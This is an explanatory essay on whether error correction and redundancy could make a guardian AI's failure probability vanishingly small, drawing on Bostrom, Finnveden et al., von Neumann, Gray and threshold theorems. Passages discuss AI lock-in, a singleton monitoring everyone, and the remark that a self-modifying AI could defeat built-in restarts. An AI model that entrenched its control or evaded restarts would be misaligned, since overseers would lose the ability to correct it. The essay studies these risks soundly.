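# Can error correction and redundancy make a guardian AI's chance of failure vanishingly small?

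## What is the argument that a guardian AI could be made almost certain never to fail?

A guardian AI is an AI system with lasting power to protect humanity from catastrophe. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from the literature on existential risk, the risk of events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, a machine that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, could help to "reduce or eliminate other existential risks", such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology. He also noted that artificial minds cost almost nothing to copy once the first one exists. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he used the name "singleton" for the political arrangement that such a protector would bring about, a world order with one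 decision-maker at the top that can head off any threat to its own existence. He suggested that the machine might only enforce a few background conditions, including security, and that people would hardly notice it from day to day. He thought that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" once it had formed.

Some writers on existential risk believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will soon drop to a permanently low level. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) suggested in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that the arguments for this belief are too weak unless they appeal to AI. If he is right, the hope of lasting safety depends heavily on something like a guardian AI, and on how long it would keep working.

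### How low the failure rate has to be

The hazard rate of a system is the probability that it fails per unit of time, given that it has survived so far. When the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the cumulative failure probability, meaning the chance of at least one fatal failure in a period of length *t*, is

1 − exp(−*ht*),

and the chance of getting through the whole period is exp(−*ht*). Each year multiplies the chance of survival by a number slightly below one, and a long enough run of such multiplications brings any starting value close to zero.

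A guardian with a hazard rate of one in a million per year would be very reliable by ordinary standards, since its chance of failing within a century is about 0.01 per cent. Over a billion years, however, *ht* is 1,000, and the chance of survival is exp(−1,000), or about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵. A 99 per cent chance of lasting a billion years requires a hazard rate of about one in a hundred billion per year, and the same chance of lasting a million years requires about one in a hundred million per year.

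Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, works through the same problem in centuries. If the risk in each century is *r*, the cumulative risk over *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, and a billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must fall to about 1.8 in a million (he prints 1.6, but his formula gives 1.8). Many of the writers he is answering put the risk for the present century at 15 to 20 per cent. He objects that a change in cumulative risk that sounds tiny can require an enormous cut in the risk per century. Anyone who promises a permanent guardian is promising a cut of this kind.

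### Copies and votes

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect or disturbance in one part, from a failure, which is the whole system doing the wrong thing or stopping. A memory cell that flips from 0 to 1 is a fault. Whether it causes a failure depends on what other information or parts the system can use, and redundancy means adding more of these.

Suppose a single bit, a 0 or a 1, is stored as three copies, or replicas, on separate devices, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in a year. At the end of each year, a component called the voter compares the replicas and passes on the majority's answer. If one copy has flipped, the other two outvote it, and the system repairs it by copying from a good one. The vote goes wrong only when two or three copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The system therefore goes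 wrong about once in 3,400 years, compared with about once in 100 years for each device alone.

The calculation multiplies 0.01 by 0.01, which is valid only if the faults are independent, meaning that learning one copy had flipped would not change the estimated chance that the others had. If all three devices share a power supply and a surge flips the bits, the copies flip together and three are no more reliable than one.

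With independence granted, more copies help enormously. The table extends the example, assuming a voter that never errs and a repair every year.

| Copies of the bit | Chance of a wrong majority in a given year | Chance of no failure in a million years | Chance of no failure in a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 71% | practically zero |
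| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 99.96% | 64% |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | over 99.9999% | 99.94% |

Each extra pair of copies divides the yearly chance of failure by 26 to 31, so the chance falls exponentially with the number of copies, and fifteen mediocre devices are enough to store a bit for a billion years.

A redundant system with a fixed number of copies will still fail eventually. With seven copies, for example, the hazard rate is very small but constant, so the cumulative probability of failure climbs towards certainty. One remedy is to choose a time horizon and use enough copies to make failure unlikely within it. The other is to keep adding copies so that the hazard rate keeps falling. If the rate starts at one in a million per year and halves every century, the chance of ever failing stays below 0.02 per cent. The rate has to fall fast enough, though. If it falls only in proportion to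 1/*t*, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the system eventually fails.

In practice engineers seldom rely on voting among whole copies alone. They also use checksums. A checksum is a short number computed from the data and stored, so that recomputing it later will reveal a change. Because it identifies bad copies, one good copy out of three is enough, where a vote would need two. In the example above, a checksum that caught every flip would reduce the yearly chance of losing the bit from about 0.0003 to one in a million. An error-correcting code adds extra symbols to the data in a pattern that lets a reader correct a limited number of errors. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that at any transmission rate below it there are codes that make the chance of error as small as one likes. The result also applies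 to storage. For long enough messages, it requires only a fixed proportion of extra symbols, however small the target chance of error.

### The argument of *AGI and Lock-in*

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), now hosted by the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case for near-permanent stability. It examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make possible lock-in, a state in which some set of values or institutions keeps control for a very long time. AGI here means AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper covers more than guardian AIs, but one of its examples is a permanent ban on weapons of mass destruction, and an AI system that enforced such a ban would be a guardian AI. Its argument about redundancy is as follows.

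1. Digital systems can store values in great detail, including how those values apply to new cases.
2. Error correction can practically eliminate small random errors in storing, sending and processing that information.
3. Copies in many distant places allow an institution to survive any local accident, because it can replace whatever it loses from the copies that remain.
4. So only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt the institution.

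Values are harder to store than words. Writing preserves words very well, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can now find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology, because they recorded too little of their views. The proposal is therefore to store minds, so that future decision-makers could put new questions to them. These minds might be whole-brain emulations (working digital copies of human brains) or AI systems that have spent a long time discussing edge cases with the people whose values they are to preserve. A stored mind is a larger and more complicated file, but the mathematics of copies applies to it as it would to any other file.

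The argument for error correction relies on the arithmetic of the three-copy example. The chance that scattered accidental damage will outvote the good copies falls exponentially as an institution adds copies. The argument extends this to computation, where errors could otherwise accumulate from one step to the next. An institution can break a computation into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware, and feed the most common output into the next part. The added hardware needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of operations, *w*, to hold the error rate steady as *w* grows. The argument also draws on a calculation of the extra storage that a billion years would require.

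Finnveden and colleagues write that these methods "assume that the stored or communicated numbers are discrete" and "make some assumptions about how different errors are independent". Discreteness matters because a cell that may hold only 0 or 1 can drift a little and still have an obvious nearest value to return to, whereas there is no way to tell from a drifted continuous quantity where it began. Almost all present AI systems run on discrete numbers, so this condition is easy to meet. Independence is harder to meet. They think it is a fair assumption for small hardware errors but say it does not hold for larger events. A meteor that hits a computer, for example, affects all of its bits at once, and no error-correcting code inside that computer can help.

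Their answer to the meteor is to spread the institution's sites around the world. Events big enough to cause many errors together are rare, and people or monitoring systems tend to notice them, so the institution has time to rebuild a lost site before it loses another. To destroy everything, an event would have to strike the whole world at about the same time. They take the rate of such events from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 for this century. Spread evenly, that is about one in a million per year, the same rate that made survival over a billion years hopeless in the arithmetic above.

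They reply that Ord's figure describes a danger to humans. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because their dust would block sunlight for some years and kill plants, and machines with nuclear power or stored energy could survive that. Biological pandemics would not affect machines. Something like a computer virus might in principle evolve by accident, but evolution depends on copying errors, and error correction removes nearly all of those. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but the institution could have spread to a few nearby solar systems long before then.

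This is not a measurement of the hazard rate. For the institution to last a million years with 99 per cent confidence, events that destroy every copy must happen less than about once in a hundred million years. The geological record is some help here, because the largest asteroid to strike the Earth in that time, the one that killed the dinosaurs, did its worldwide damage mostly through the atmosphere. For a billion years, such events must happen less than once in a hundred billion years. That is several times the age of the universe, so no record could confirm the rate. The claim has to rest on reasoning that covers everything that could reach every copy at once. Finnveden and colleagues are accordingly most confident about millions of years on Earth. For billions or trillions of years, they list alien civilisations, the technical demands of space travel and unpredictable physical events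 as further difficulties. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a trillion-year stable society is possible.

The other exception in the conclusion, intelligent action, is large because it includes attackers, rival states and other AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues deal with these by assuming that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and can monitor everyone else as closely as it needs to. Here they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is very centralised. They are also less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing the stored values as they learn and adapt than that the values can be stored.

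### Good values or bad

The argument applies to bad values as much as good ones, because copies and codes protect a mistaken goal as faithfully as a wise one. Finnveden and colleagues describe a technical possibility and say that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, while some stability may be necessary to protect basic human rights or to keep bad values out for good. Bostrom described the danger in 2005. When one state among many turns bad, others may overtake or invade it, and its people may leave. With a singleton, he wrote, "All the eggs are in one basket." A thousand replicas of the same guardian would not remove this danger, because they would all hold the same values.

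Formation Research, an organisation that works on reducing the risk of lock-in, accepts the argument about error correction and is alarmed by its implication that a digital ruler would not vary as a succession of human rulers does. In North Korea, each change of leader brought some variation in personality, health and competence despite every effort at continuity. The organisation therefore looks for ways to make a digital ruler less stable: adding random noise to a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) while it runs, building in a limited lifespan, or forcing regular restarts that return its goals to an earlier state. It concedes that the noise would probably make the system worse at everything else too.

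Finnveden and colleagues recommend frequently resetting an AI system to a well-tested state to keep it loyal to its original values, whereas Formation Research recommends restarts to reduce a system's control over the world. Much would depend on who controls the restarts. Formation Research adds that a built-in restart would fail against a system sophisticated enough to modify its own architecture, and it offers these ideas only for digital entities of roughly human level.

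## How can unreliable parts make a reliable machine?

The arithmetic of copies and votes assumed a voter that never errs, but any real voter is made of parts that can fail, like the parts it compares. A guardian AI would also have to compute with its data, not just store them, so a wrong result at one step would become an input to the next. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how far a machine can overcome the errors of its own parts. The text comes from his lectures at the California Institute of Technology and was published in 1956.

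He called the basic parts of a machine organs, with both vacuum tubes and neurons in mind. An organ receives signals of 0 or 1 on its input lines and sends out one such signal. It sends the wrong signal with probability ε, regardless of what the rest of the machine is doing or what errors have occurred elsewhere. He assumed that ε is below ½, because an organ that is usually wrong can be treated as one that usually computes the opposite function correctly.

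Even a small ε ruins a long computation if nothing corrects the errors. A loop can store one bit by passing it repeatedly through a single organ. If the bit is right with probability ρ after some number of cycles, then after one more cycle it is right with probability (1 − ε)ρ + ε(1 − ρ). A bit that starts out right is therefore right after *s* cycles with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^*s*. With ε = 0.01, that is 57 per cent after 100 cycles and practically 50 per cent after 500. Von Neumann called this irrelevance, meaning that the loop's output has practically nothing to do with its input.

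### The majority organ

If a machine sends out its answer on a single line, one component produces that final signal, and that component errs with probability ε. The machine's chance of error therefore can't be lower than ε, however reliable its earlier stages are. Von Neumann first asked how close to this limit a machine can get.

His tool was the majority organ, which has three input lines and sends out whichever value appears on at least two of them. Suppose that the three lines should all carry the same value, and that each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability

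3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³.

This is the sum that gave 0.0003 for three copies with a 1 per cent chance of flipping. Now the voter can err too. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the organ works, or if the majority is right and the organ errs. Adding the two cases gives the chance η* that the output is wrong:

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

In a long computation the output of one vote becomes an input to a later one, so the important question is where this formula leads when one applies it over and over. It can only settle at a fixed point, a value of η for which η* = η. One fixed point is always ½, since a vote among coin tosses is a coin toss. To find the others, subtract η from both sides, divide out the factor (η − ½), and solve the quadratic equation that remains:

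(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0, so η = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

The expression under the root is positive only if ε is below 1/6. There is then a low fixed point, which von Neumann called η₀, and repeated voting moves every starting error under ½ towards it. If ε is 1/6 or more, there is no fixed point under ½, and repeated voting raises those errors towards ½.

If ε = 0.01 and the lines are wrong one time in five (η = 0.2), then 3η² − 2η³ is 0.12 − 0.016 = 0.104. Multiplying by 0.98 and adding 0.01 gives 0.1119, so a single vote almost halves the error. The table continues this calculation and compares it with an organ with ε = 0.2, above the limit.

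| Successive votes | Chance of error, ε = 0.01 | Chance of error, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
| 1 | 0.1119 | 0.2624 |
| 2 | 0.0441 | 0.3023 |
| 3 | 0.0155 | 0.3313 |
| 4 | 0.0107 | 0.3539 |
| 5 | 0.0103 | 0.3723 |
| 6 | 0.0103 | 0.3876 |

With the good organ, the error rate settles at 0.0103, only slightly above the organ's own rate of 0.01, so voting nearly reaches the last-part limit. Voting makes lines worse if their error rate starts below 0.0103. The bad organ adds more errors at each vote than the vote removes. Votes among more lines tolerate worse organs. Sun (2025) extends the analysis in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* and gets a limit of about 0.23 on the organ's error rate for a vote among five.

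### From a vote to a whole computation

The formula assumes that the three lines should carry the same value, but computation mostly combines lines that should carry different values. As Sun notes, a majority organ with one input held at 0 computes the logical AND of the other two, since its output is 1 only when both are 1. If those two inputs should be 1 and 0, the correct output is 0, but a single error on the second line changes it to 1, because no other line carries a copy of that value to outvote the error. In such cases von Neumann could guarantee only that the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η, which is larger than η, so this bound grows at every such step.

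His remedy was to make three copies of everything that leads up to a computing organ and have majority organs vote on each input before the organ computes. The vote reduces the error from η to η*, and the computing organ raises it again to at most ε + 3η*. If that is no more than η, the error stays bounded however long the computation is.

This condition is much stricter than ε < 1/6. Von Neumann found that it has a solution only when ε is below 0.0073 (0.73 per cent). At that value the error on a line is about 6 per cent; a vote reduces it to about 1.75 per cent, and the computing step brings it back up to 6. To keep the error on every line at 2 per cent, the organs must err no more than 0.41 per cent of the time. He remarked that 0.0073 had "no absolute significance" and that more rounds of voting per step would raise this limit, whereas 1/6 was a true limit for votes among three. *Reliable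 computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) lists later proofs that reach 1/6 for some sets of parts.

The size of the machine is a worse problem than the error rate. Each step added to the longest chain from input to output triples the machinery before it, so a computation µ steps deep needs about 3^µ organs. Von Neumann thought 160 steps a modest depth even for a conventional calculation, and 3¹⁶⁰ is about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe. At 200 steps, the number is about 10¹⁹ times larger. A guardian AI that worked for a million years would perform far longer chains of steps.

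### Bundles of lines

Von Neumann got around both the size and the last-part limit with a method he called multiplexing. Each line of the original machine becomes a bundle of *N* lines that together carry one bit. The bundle means 1 if nearly all its lines carry a 1, and 0 if nearly none do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. No single line holds the answer, so one faulty organ can't spoil it.

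Each organ of the original machine becomes two stages. The executive stage does the computing with *N* copies of the organ, and copy 17, for example, takes line 17 from each input bundle. This works but degrades the signal. Von Neumann gave an example with bundles of five lines feeding majority organs. Two of the input bundles mean 1 and have four lines on, and the third means 0 and has no lines on. If the faulty lines in the first two bundles are in different positions, the output has only three lines on, so it is 40 per cent wrong although those two bundles were each 20 per cent wrong.

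The restoring stage repairs this damage. It splits every line of the bundle into three, shuffles the 3*N* lines, and passes them in threes to *N* majority organs. If 20 per cent of the lines are wrong at first, about 10 per cent are wrong after one stage and 3 per cent after two, assuming the majority organs make no errors. Von Neumann compared the arrangement to electrical circuits in which some vacuum tubes perform logic and others only amplify the signal.

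Without the shuffle, which he called a random permutation, the three lines that reach a majority organ would all be branches of the same line, so they would always agree and the vote would correct nothing. The shuffle makes it likely that the three lines come from different places and that their errors are independent.

For the full calculation he changed to a simpler organ, now known as a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. NAND gates alone are enough to build any logical function. A restoring stage made from them also inverts the signal, so the machine needs two such stages in a row, and each original organ becomes 3*N* organs in total. He found that the best threshold was 7 per cent, so a bundle means 1 if at least 93 per cent of its lines are on and 0 if at most 7 per cent are.

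He reported only the results of this calculation, but his formulas for the separate stages let us work through a bad case. Suppose both input bundles are only just acceptable, with 93 per cent of their lines on, and ε is 0.005. The output should be 0.

1. After the executive stage, 13.9 per cent of the lines are on. The bundle is now in the forbidden zone.
2. After one restoring stage, 97.6 per cent are on. The signal is inverted and much cleaner.
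3. After the second restoring stage, 5.2 per cent are on, and the bundle is an acceptable 0 again.

With ε = 0.0107, the same steps end at 7.0 per cent, which leaves no margin. Von Neumann gave 0.0107 as the upper bound on ε. Above it, the typical output of a bad case is outside the permitted range, and a larger bundle cannot help because it only brings the result closer to the typical output.

### How large a bundle has to be

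When ε is below the bound, the machine malfunctions only by chance. With ε = 0.005, typically 5.2 per cent of the output lines are wrong and the limit is 7 per cent, so random scatter would have to cover a gap of 1.8 percentage points. Scatter in a proportion shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of lines. For 20,000 lines it is about 0.2 of a percentage point, roughly a ninth of the gap. Von Neumann put the ratio of gap to scatter at 0.062√*N*, and the chance that a normally distributed quantity strays that far from its mean falls exponentially with *N*.

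| Lines per bundle, *N* | Chance of malfunction per operation, as von Neumann printed it | The same, as his modern editor recomputed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.98 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.08 × 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.68 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.20 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.52 × 10⁻²³ |

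The last column comes from Michael Godfrey of Stanford University, who edited the lectures in 2010. He wrote in a note that equation (27), the shortcut formula printed above the table, is in error, and that von Neumann must have used some other approximation. But the printed shortcut comes close to von Neumann's own column. It disagrees with the formula it is supposed to simplify, because its exponent is about 3 per cent too large, as one would expect if von Neumann had worked with 0.063 and printed 0.062. At 25,000 lines the two columns differ by a factor of nearly five, which about 800 extra lines would make up for.

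Von Neumann applied the table to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. He wanted it to run for eight hours between errors. The tubes perform about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in that time, so the chance of malfunction per operation has to be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. That falls between the rows for 10,000 and 20,000 lines, and he interpolated to get 14,000 lines. The corrected column gives almost the same number. At three organs per line, the machine would need about 105 million tubes to do the work of 2,500. He called the technique impractical for the components of his day, though perhaps not for future components or for neurons.

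Increasing the bundle by 25 per cent, to 17,500 lines, makes the machine 1,600 times more reliable. He then repeated the calculation with guessed figures for the human nervous system, 10¹³ organs operating ten times a second and 10,000 years between serious errors, and got 28,000 lines. Reducing the 10,000 years to six months barely changed the answer, and he concluded that about 20,000 lines would be enough for almost any demanding purpose.

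The same calculation extends to the time spans that matter for a guardian AI. Over a billion years, the computer with 2,500 tubes would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a bundle of roughly 28,000 lines would be enough to limit it to one error on average. Doubling the hardware raises the average time between errors from eight hours to a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues appealed to this logarithmic growth in hardware when they argued that an institution could keep its computations free of error indefinitely. Tan and colleagues credit von Neumann with the original argument for it and R. L. Dobrushin and S. I. Ortyukov with a rigorous proof. The billion-year figure holds only if the tubes keep erring independently and exactly 0.5 per cent of the time.

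### What multiplexing takes for granted

Multiplexing, like storage, depends on discrete values. Von Neumann considered letting the proportion of lines in a bundle that are on represent any number between 0 and 1, which would carry far more information. But with 20,000 lines, each operation would add an error of roughly 1 per cent, and after a moderate number of operations the results would be "more likely to resemble a random sampling of numbers than mathematics". He noted that a restoring stage could have more than two stable levels, say at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but these are discrete values again.

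He had doubts about the shuffle too. In a machine whose signals return to where they started, errors can return with them, and he warned that sometimes "the machine remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them". His example is a single NAND organ whose output feeds back into its own inputs. It fires at every other moment, and it stores a bit by firing at either the even moments or the odd ones. One mistake shifts it from even to odd, and it then keeps firing regularly with the wrong bit until another mistake occurs. Without a shuffle, the loops in a bundle go wrong separately and nothing corrects them. The shuffle mixes the lines on every round so that the majority can correct the wrong ones.

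But a wiring diagram is fixed, so its permutation of the lines is not random. Von Neumann admitted that he had "carefully sidestepped" the matter. He restated it as a precise mathematical problem and proposed a rearrangement that numbers the lines in binary and moves the last digit of each number to the front. He thought this would solve the problem but gave no proof. Later researchers found explicit constructions, according to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023), though these still need connections between distant parts of the machine. *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation* (2016) describes the random rewiring at every restoring stage as a major obstacle to using the method in practice.

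Von Neumann's most important reservation is about ε, which every result above treats as a constant that applies to each organ at each moment, regardless of what has happened before. He called this "an unrealistic assumption". An organ may fail more often with some inputs than with others, its error rate may change with its age and surroundings, and no two organs are quite alike. Near the start of the lectures he had described a more realistic model, in which malfunctions depend on each other and on the state of the machine, but the chance that an organ errs in any given state is still at most ε. He chose the simpler model, and at the end he described what a better treatment would involve but said he would not attempt it.

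Even the more realistic model would exclude a power surge that damages every copy at once. The chance that any given tube errs during the surge may be close to 1, so any ε that is an upper bound on that chance would be too large to be useful.

In his introduction, von Neumann called his treatment of error "unsatisfactory and ad hoc". He hoped for a theory of error modelled, like information theory, on thermodynamics. He did show, remarkably, that if the parts are good enough and their errors are independent, there is no limit to how reliable the whole machine can be, and making it more reliable takes few additional resources.

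### Why commercial machines use two copies

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), the computer scientist Jim Gray asked why nobody builds computers with 20,000 lines for every bit. He worked for Tandem Computers, which sold fault-tolerant machines to customers such as banks, and these machines ran with a redundancy of two. Gray wrote that von Neumann's model needed a redundancy of 20,000 to run for 100 years between failures. The 100-year figure is not in von Neumann's lectures, which use examples of eight hours, six months and 10,000 years, but 20,000 is a fair summary of the bundle sizes.

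Gray's explanation is that von Neumann's design had redundancy without modularity. In the multiplexed machine, a malfunction in any bundle counts as a failure of the whole machine. Commercial designers divide a machine into modules, such as processors and disks, and confine each fault to the module where it occurs. They also make each module fail-fast, meaning it either works properly or stops. A module might check its own results, or send a regular signal while it is running so that a missing signal reveals a fault. When a module stops, a spare takes over within seconds, and a technician replaces the failed module later.

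Two copies are enough if a faulty one stops instead of giving a wrong answer. When two running modules disagree, there is no majority to settle which is right, but if the faulty one has stopped, the system can use the other's answer. A checksum does the same for stored data by revealing which copy is corrupted.

Gray gave the example of a pair of disks that hold the same information. Each fails about once in 10,000 hours, so one of them fails about every 5,000 hours. If replacing it takes 24 hours, the data are lost only if the other disk also fails in that time, which has a 0.24 per cent chance. The pair should then keep the data for around two million hours, or about 240 years. Gray's own figure is over 1,000 years, which would require disks that last about twice as long; he did say that they were rated "above" 10,000 hours. Either way, a second disk and prompt repair increase the expected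 time before data loss from about one year to centuries. He added that failures in practice "are not quite independent".

Modularity probably explains less than Gray suggested. He granted that von Neumann's components were less reliable than transistors, but the difference is enormous. Gray's disks failed about once a year, while the computer with 2,500 tubes would make about 2.5 million errors per second at ε = 0.005. Such a machine has no time to stop a module for repair, so it has to outvote errors at every step as they happen. Multiplexing makes very unreliable parts usable, but engineers after von Neumann mostly got better parts instead.

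Gray's pair of modules is safe only if a faulty module really does stop, and the checks that stop it are themselves made of parts that can fail. Von Neumann's multiplexed machine, by contrast, can contain organs that give wrong answers undetected, provided there are not too many of them. Gray also judged that adding a third module to a commercial machine would gain almost nothing, because with two, hardware was no longer the usual cause of failure.

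## What do the threshold theorems prove, and what do they assume?

Von Neumann calculated how reliable one design could be when built from one kind of part. Mathematicians later generalized his result into theorems about circuits, and then about memories, grids of identical cells and quantum computers. Each of these threshold theorems proves that if the error rate per part is below some threshold greater than zero, adding redundancy can make the whole system as reliable as desired.

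For circuits, choose a set of gate types from which one can build every logical function. Take any circuit of *w* perfect gates, any error rate ε below the threshold, and any target δ, however small. There is then a second circuit that does the same computation with gates that err independently with probability ε, and it goes wrong with probability at most δ. It needs at most

*C* · *w* · log(*w*/δ)

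gates, where *C* depends on ε and on the gate types but not on the computation. As in von Neumann's machine, the answer has to come out on a bundle of lines.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Without redundancy, a circuit of *w* gates goes wrong with probability at most *w*ε. Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, calls this bound crude, and it is useless once *w* exceeds 1/ε. In a redundant circuit, the chance that a bundle malfunctions in one operation falls exponentially with its number of lines *N*, so we can write it as *A* exp(−*cN*) for some constants *A* and *c*. Over *w* operations the chance of a malfunction is at most *w* times as large. The operations therefore share a failure budget of δ:

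*wA* exp(−*cN*) ≤ δ, so *N* ≥ (1/*c*) ln(*Aw*/δ).

If a computation is ten times longer, each operation must be ten times less likely to fail to keep the same overall chance of failure. Adding a fixed number of lines to each bundle achieves this. In the corrected column of von Neumann's table, that number is between 1,000 and 1,200.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. The chance that *k* particular parts all err at once is ε^*k*, and a computation with *w* operations has about *w* opportunities for this to happen. It becomes likely when *w*ε^*k* reaches 1, which happens at *k* = ln *w* / ln(1/ε). For the computer that ran for a billion years in the last section, with *w* = 1.6 × 10²⁵ and ε = 0.005, that gives *k* ≈ 11. Gács (1989), in *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays*, concludes that no crucial piece of information may depend on fewer than about log *w* cells. Von Neumann's bundles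 also grow in proportion to log *w*, but at 28,000 lines they are thousands of times larger than this argument requires.

### How much redundancy circuits need

Dobrushin and Ortyukov proved that von Neumann's logarithmic redundancy is enough, and in 1977 they also claimed that some computations need it. Their example was parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, found two questionable steps in the proof and replaced them.

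1. A gate that errs with probability ε behaves exactly like a gate whose input wires sometimes flip their signals. One can therefore assume that every wire flips with some small probability *d*.
2. If an input bit enters the circuit on *m* wires, all *m* flip with probability *d*^*m*. The circuit then receives a unanimous wrong report and has no means of discovering the mistake.
3. Changing any one input bit changes the parity. If each of *n* bits is wrong with probability *q*, the parity is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2*q*)^*n*, which is close to a coin toss once *nq* is large.
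4. So *n* · *d*^*m* has to stay small, and *m* has to grow in proportion to log *n*.

This lower limit is small in practice. With a million input bits, two-input gates and ε = 0.005, getting the right answer two times in three requires an average of only about 2.4 wires per bit.

*Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates* (Gács and Gál, 1994) extended the result to every function with high sensitivity, meaning that some input has many bits, any one of which would change the answer if flipped. If there are *s* such bits, a reliable circuit needs on the order of *s* log *s* noisy gates. *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) showed that almost all functions need only a constant factor more gates than they would without noise. That result has limited practical use because almost all functions need circuits too large to build. A typical function of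 100 inputs takes on the order of 10²⁸ gates even when the gates are perfect. But Pippenger also proved the constant factor for many specific functions, so the logarithmic factor is a worst case.

### How bad the parts may be

The exact thresholds concern formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Pippenger's 1986 lecture includes a proof that formulas can't compute reliably if their gates err too often. A gate that errs with probability ε passes on at most a fraction 1 − 2ε of the information its inputs carry about any one original bit. If each gate has three inputs, that information can grow by a factor of at most 3(1 − 2ε) from one layer to the next. When ε is 1/3 or more, this factor is at most one, and the information fades as the formula gets deeper.

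Later proofs found that the exact limit on a gate's error rate is 1/6 for formulas of three-input gates, the figure von Neumann found for votes among three, and (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9 per cent, for formulas of two-input gates. These proofs assume that every gate errs with probability exactly ε. Pippenger's scheme for three-input gates works up to only about 9.5 per cent, but it needs each gate to be right with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the others have done. The difference matters because a design tuned to a known amount of noise can fail when there is less of it. Unger (2010) found that an adversary who can only make some gates more reliable can still prevent reliable computation.

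Making a computation reliable takes more time as well as more gates. When three-input gates err less than about 1.6 per cent of the time, Pippenger's reliable formulas are about twice as deep as those built from perfect gates, and so take about twice as long. The delay shrinks as the gates improve. By his equation for very good gates, it is roughly 10 per cent when they err once in a million operations.

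### Storing data in faulty memory

A computer also has to keep its data while it works, even though its memory cells and the circuits that correct them can fail. Taylor took up this problem in *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968). He used an error-correcting code that protects many bits together, so he did not need a separate set of copies for each bit. According to Gács and Reif's summary in *A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array* (1988), a memory for *K* bits needs a number of unreliable parts only proportional to *K*, and it holds the data for a time that grows as a power of *K*. Kuznetsov later improved this to a time that grows exponentially with *K*.

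No design can make the time to failure grow faster than exponentially with the number of cells, *n*. If each cell can flip at every step, all of them will eventually flip together, and the wait for that grows exponentially with *n*.

### Toom's rule

Von Neumann's and Taylor's circuits need wires between distant parts. Gács and Reif object that a longer wire is more likely to corrupt its signal, and that no arrangement in three-dimensional space keeps all the wires short as the machine grows. A cellular automaton avoids this problem because it is a grid of identical cells, each of which updates its state based only on itself and its near neighbours.

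Under Toom's rule, each cell of a flat grid takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. According to *Squeezing codes* (Lake and Ro, 2025), other researchers studied the rule numerically in 1969, before Andrei Toom proved in 1974 that it resists noise. Suppose the grid stores a 0 as a 0 in every cell, and noise has turned a block of nine cells to 1. The table shows how the block changes, with north at the top and 0s all around it.

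| Row of the block | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Middle | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| South | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

The cell at the north-east corner has a 0 to its north and a 0 to its east, so the majority vote changes it to 0. The cells to its west and south then change at the next step for the same reason. The errors never spread, because no 0 outside the block has a 1 both to its north and to its east. A square block with sides of *s* cells disappears in 2*s* − 1 steps.

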